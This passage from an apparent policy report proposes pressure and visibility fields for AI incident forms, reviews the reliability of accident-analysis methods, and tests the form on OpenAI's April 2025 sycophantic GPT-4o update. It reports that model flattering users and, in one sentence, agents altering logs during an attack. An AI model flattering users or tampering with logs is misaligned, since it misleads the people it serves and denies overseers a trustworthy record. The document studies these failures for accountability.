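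Published analyses of real accidents also differ. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Two used AcciMap, and the causes they identified overlapped by 38 per cent. The other two used STAMP, the theory behind CAST, and overlapped by 65 per cent. The overlap between the two methods was only 8 per cent. Four analyses are too few to rank the methods, but the method evidently had a large effect on which causes the analysts found.

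In the test by Igene and colleagues, fifteen people who worked on safety and risk for Scotland's National Health Service split into three teams and studied a case in which a hospital performed an invasive heart procedure on the wrong patient. The case notes contained no evidence about pressures from outside the hospital, but two teams added waiting times and targets to their charts, and one of them specified government targets. The hospital was in the United States, so the teams were probably describing pressures they knew from their own jobs. Igene and colleagues allowed such inferences and labelled them, but on a form without labels, the inferences would look like findings.

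Researchers disagree about whether HFACS is reliable. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell reviewed 14 papers in *Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* and found that most reported acceptable agreement. Wiegmann and Shappell created the system. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only six of the papers had tested agreement between coders, and five of those had found the system unreliable. Three of the five had reported acceptable agreement overall, but largely because coders agreed on which codes obviously did not apply.

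For example, suppose two people use the US military's version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes, and each ticks five, with only one in common. They agree on that code and on the 138 that neither ticked, which is 139 out of 147, or 95 per cent. But they agree on only one of the nine codes that at least one of them ticked.

Shappell answered that the detailed codes are not part of HFACS and that organisations should reduce their number rather than abandon the system. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016), a study that he and Wiegmann co-wrote, gives him some support. In it, 125 trained professionals classified 95 causes with acceptable consistency. But the researchers had chosen five causes for each of the 19 categories, so every cause fitted a category. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (Olsen, 2011),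 air traffic controllers and human factors specialists coded the findings of 14 incident reports, and agreement was low in both groups.

Training and clear descriptions of each cause seem to help people a great deal in classifying causes, but a company employee filling in an AI incident form may have neither. It would therefore be better for the form to ask for facts a second person can check, such as a date or the number of days spent on testing. Trained analysts can classify the causes later, preferably two of them working separately.

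### The fields

The fields below are this report's own, based on the investigations, forms and laws in the earlier sections. No published form contains them, and nobody has yet tested them in use.

| Pressure field | What to write | Evidence required | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target date | The date, who set it, and what would have happened if it had slipped | Every version of the release calendar | Release manager | Date in the first report, the rest in the final one |
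| Competitor or revenue trigger | Any rival's launch, sales goal or usage target that affected the timing, and any that the investigator ruled out | Launch proposals and dated messages | An investigator from outside the product team | Final |
| Testing time | Days planned, days used, and any test that the team dropped | The original test plan and the test logs | Head of testing | Final |
| Staffing | People planned and people available, with overtime | Rotas and time records | Team manager | Final |
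| Waivers and changed standards | The old limit, the new limit, the reason, and who approved the change | Signed approvals and change logs | Head of safety | Final |
| Objections | Who objected, who heard, in what words, and what happened next | Tickets, messages and testers' notes | The outside investigator | Any open objection in the first report, the rest in the final one |
| Earlier similar events | Dates, how staff classified each event, and what they fixed | Incident logs and complaints | Incident response team | Known events in the first report, a full search in the final one |

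The published version can give job titles, while the investigator keeps the names. Readers need to know that a head of sales moved the launch, but rarely who that person was.

The visibility fields cover what the reporting company could and could not see.

| Visibility field | What to write | Evidence required | Who fills it in | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How and when the company learned | The source, chosen from a fixed list, and the dates when the event happened, data arrived, an employee first knew and the company reported | The alert or complaint, with server timestamps | Incident response team | First |
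| Share of use observed | The percentage of use for which the company keeps logs that it can read | Usage totals for each product and sales route | Data team | Estimate in the first report, figure in the final one |
| Known blind spots | Harms or customers that monitoring would miss, and dates of any outages | Design documents and outage records | Monitoring team | Final |
| Missing logs | What is missing, and whether someone deleted it, altered it or never stored it | Retention settings and deletion records | Data team | First |

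The first report should include the field for missing logs because logs can be deleted by default after as little as 30 days, and an early answer gives the company a chance to save what remains. Sidhu and colleagues recommend storing logs in a format that reveals unauthorised changes, such as those the agents made during the Hugging Face attack.

When several companies are involved, each should fill in the form for its own decisions, under a shared incident number.

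For most near misses, the first-report fields would be enough. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026), guidance for the energy industry, notes that international regulators want companies to decide clearly which incidents and near misses warrant investigation. A regulator could ask for the full form after serious harm or when several near misses look alike.

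### The form for the GPT-4o update

There is enough public evidence about OpenAI's sycophantic update to test the form. An answer below counts as known if OpenAI or a named employee has confirmed it, or if a dated public record establishes it. It counts as alleged if it depends on unnamed employees, unconfirmed press reports or a lawsuit. The answers come from OpenAI's posts, the *New York Times* investigation and, for one entry, a claim by eight US states.

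| Field | Known | Alleged | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target date | OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025. | — | Whether there was a target date, and who set it |
| Competitor or revenue trigger | OpenAI pays attention to whether people return to ChatGPT. | People who tried the update were more likely to return daily. | Whether this result or a rival affected the decision |
| Testing time | OpenAI ran automated tests, a trial with some users and checks by expert testers. | OpenAI moved between releases with too little safety testing. | Days planned and days used |
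| Staffing | — | — | How many people tested the update, and their workload |
| Waivers and changed standards | OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test specifically covered it. | — | Whether anyone proposed such a test |
| Objections | Some testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI launched it anyway. | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had a Slack channel about sycophancy. | What the person who approved the release had read |
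| Earlier similar events | Executives received puzzling emails from users in March. | — | How OpenAI classified the emails |
| How and when the company learned | After two days of complaints, OpenAI decided on 27 April that the model was misbehaving. | — | When an employee first recognised the problem |
| Share of use observed | — | — | What share of conversations OpenAI could search in April |
| Known blind spots | User ratings sometimes favour answers that agree with the user. | Investigators were not searching conversations for signs of distress. | How many people the update harmed without their complaining |
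| Missing logs | — | — | Whether OpenAI still has the conversations and the launch messages |

The "known" column leans towards tests and training because OpenAI chose most of what it confirmed. OpenAI's release calendar, test plan and approval messages, if the company kept them, would fill in much of the "unknown" column. Outsiders could at least ask for these documents by name, which is more likely to get an answer than asking whether the company felt under pressure.

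The answers marked "alleged" are not equally well supported. Four employees told reporters about the daily return rate, while the states' claim about testing is unproven and covers OpenAI's releases in general. A full form should name the type of source beside each allegation.

The form also excludes evidence from months other than the incident's, such as the hurried tests of May 2024 and the "Code Orange" of October 2025, so the answer about a target date remains unknown.

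OpenAI's records could change the explanation considerably. If they show that there was no fixed deadline and testers had all the time they wanted, hurry would be an unlikely cause, and the main question would be why managers trusted the user ratings. If they show that someone removed a sycophancy test from an early test plan to meet a deadline, the schedule would matter much more.

### Whether companies would answer honestly

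Companies have good reasons to leave these fields blank. Admitting that they rushed could help a plaintiff, embarrass an executive, or lower the price of a share offering. A form that relied on companies to volunteer their motives would probably fail.

The fields therefore require documents that people wrote for other reasons, such as release calendars for marketing staff and test plans for testers. OpenAI's early invitation to the launch party for the original GPT-4o, for example, is good evidence of a fixed launch date. Ezell and colleagues suggest that reports link to archived copies of public web pages from the time of an incident. The same practice would preserve launch announcements that a company later edits.

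Managers who expect an investigation may discuss deadlines by phone instead of in writing. Interviews can recover some of what was said if staff trust the interviewer, who should work outside the company and keep names from the employer, much as NASA does for pilots. A safe harbour for the company would also help, as would a penalty for knowingly giving a false answer. A determined company could still hide a lot, but it would have to keep its calendar, test logs and several employees' accounts consistent.

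Routine answers may be a more common problem than lies. If every report has a box for schedule pressure, staff may learn to always tick it or never tick it, without looking at what happened. The Scottish teams who added targets to an American case were experienced professionals who had volunteered their time, and a tired employee with a form due on Friday will probably take less care.

Asking for "days planned" and "days used" makes this harder, because the answers should differ from one release to the next. A company that reports 20 planned days and 20 used days in every incident would look suspicious. Regulators could check a small random sample of forms against the underlying documents, which would give every company a reason to be accurate. Writers also need to be able to answer "none found" and describe where they looked. Otherwise, so many pressure fields will encourage them to report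 pressure that wasn't there.

### When every release has a deadline

Even an honest and careful answer may explain nothing. Almost every product has a target date, and most do not cause serious harm, so a reader learns very little from the fact that a faulty release had a deadline. Hindsight bias will also make that deadline seem more important than it was.

To find out whether pressure matters, analysts need the same facts about releases that went well. Suppose a company makes 40 releases, all with deadlines, and five lead to serious incidents. The deadlines can't explain why those five failed, because the other 35 had them too. But the company's records show that teams cut the planned tests for ten of the releases.

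| | Releases | Serious incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team cut the tests | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Team completed the tests | 30 | 1 | 3% |

If cutting tests made no difference, at least four of the five incidents would fall among those ten releases by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. These numbers are invented. An analyst using real data should compare releases of similar size, because teams may cut tests most often on large, complicated releases, which would be riskier anyway. With only five incidents, one mistake in the records could also change the result noticeably.

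The presidential commission on *Challenger* used the same approach when it added the undamaged flights to the temperature data. Companies could make such comparisons possible by keeping a short record of every release's target date, planned and actual days of testing, and any changed limits or open objections. Staff would fill it in before the launch, when nobody knows how the release will turn out, so much of the form would already be complete if an incident followed. Whoever compares the records should judge how rushed each release was before learning which ones failed.

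A company may count a rushed release as a success only because nobody noticed the harm it did. If teams in a hurry also put off setting up monitoring, their releases will look safer than they were. Analysts should therefore compare releases where the company could observe a similar share of use.

OpenAI could compare the April update with its other major updates to GPT-4o. If those updates had just as little testing time and testers had expressed similar doubts about them, neither fact would explain why the April version was so much more sycophantic, and the changes to its training would be the more likely cause. If the April update had less testing or stronger objections, OpenAI would have reason to re-examine its decision to launch.
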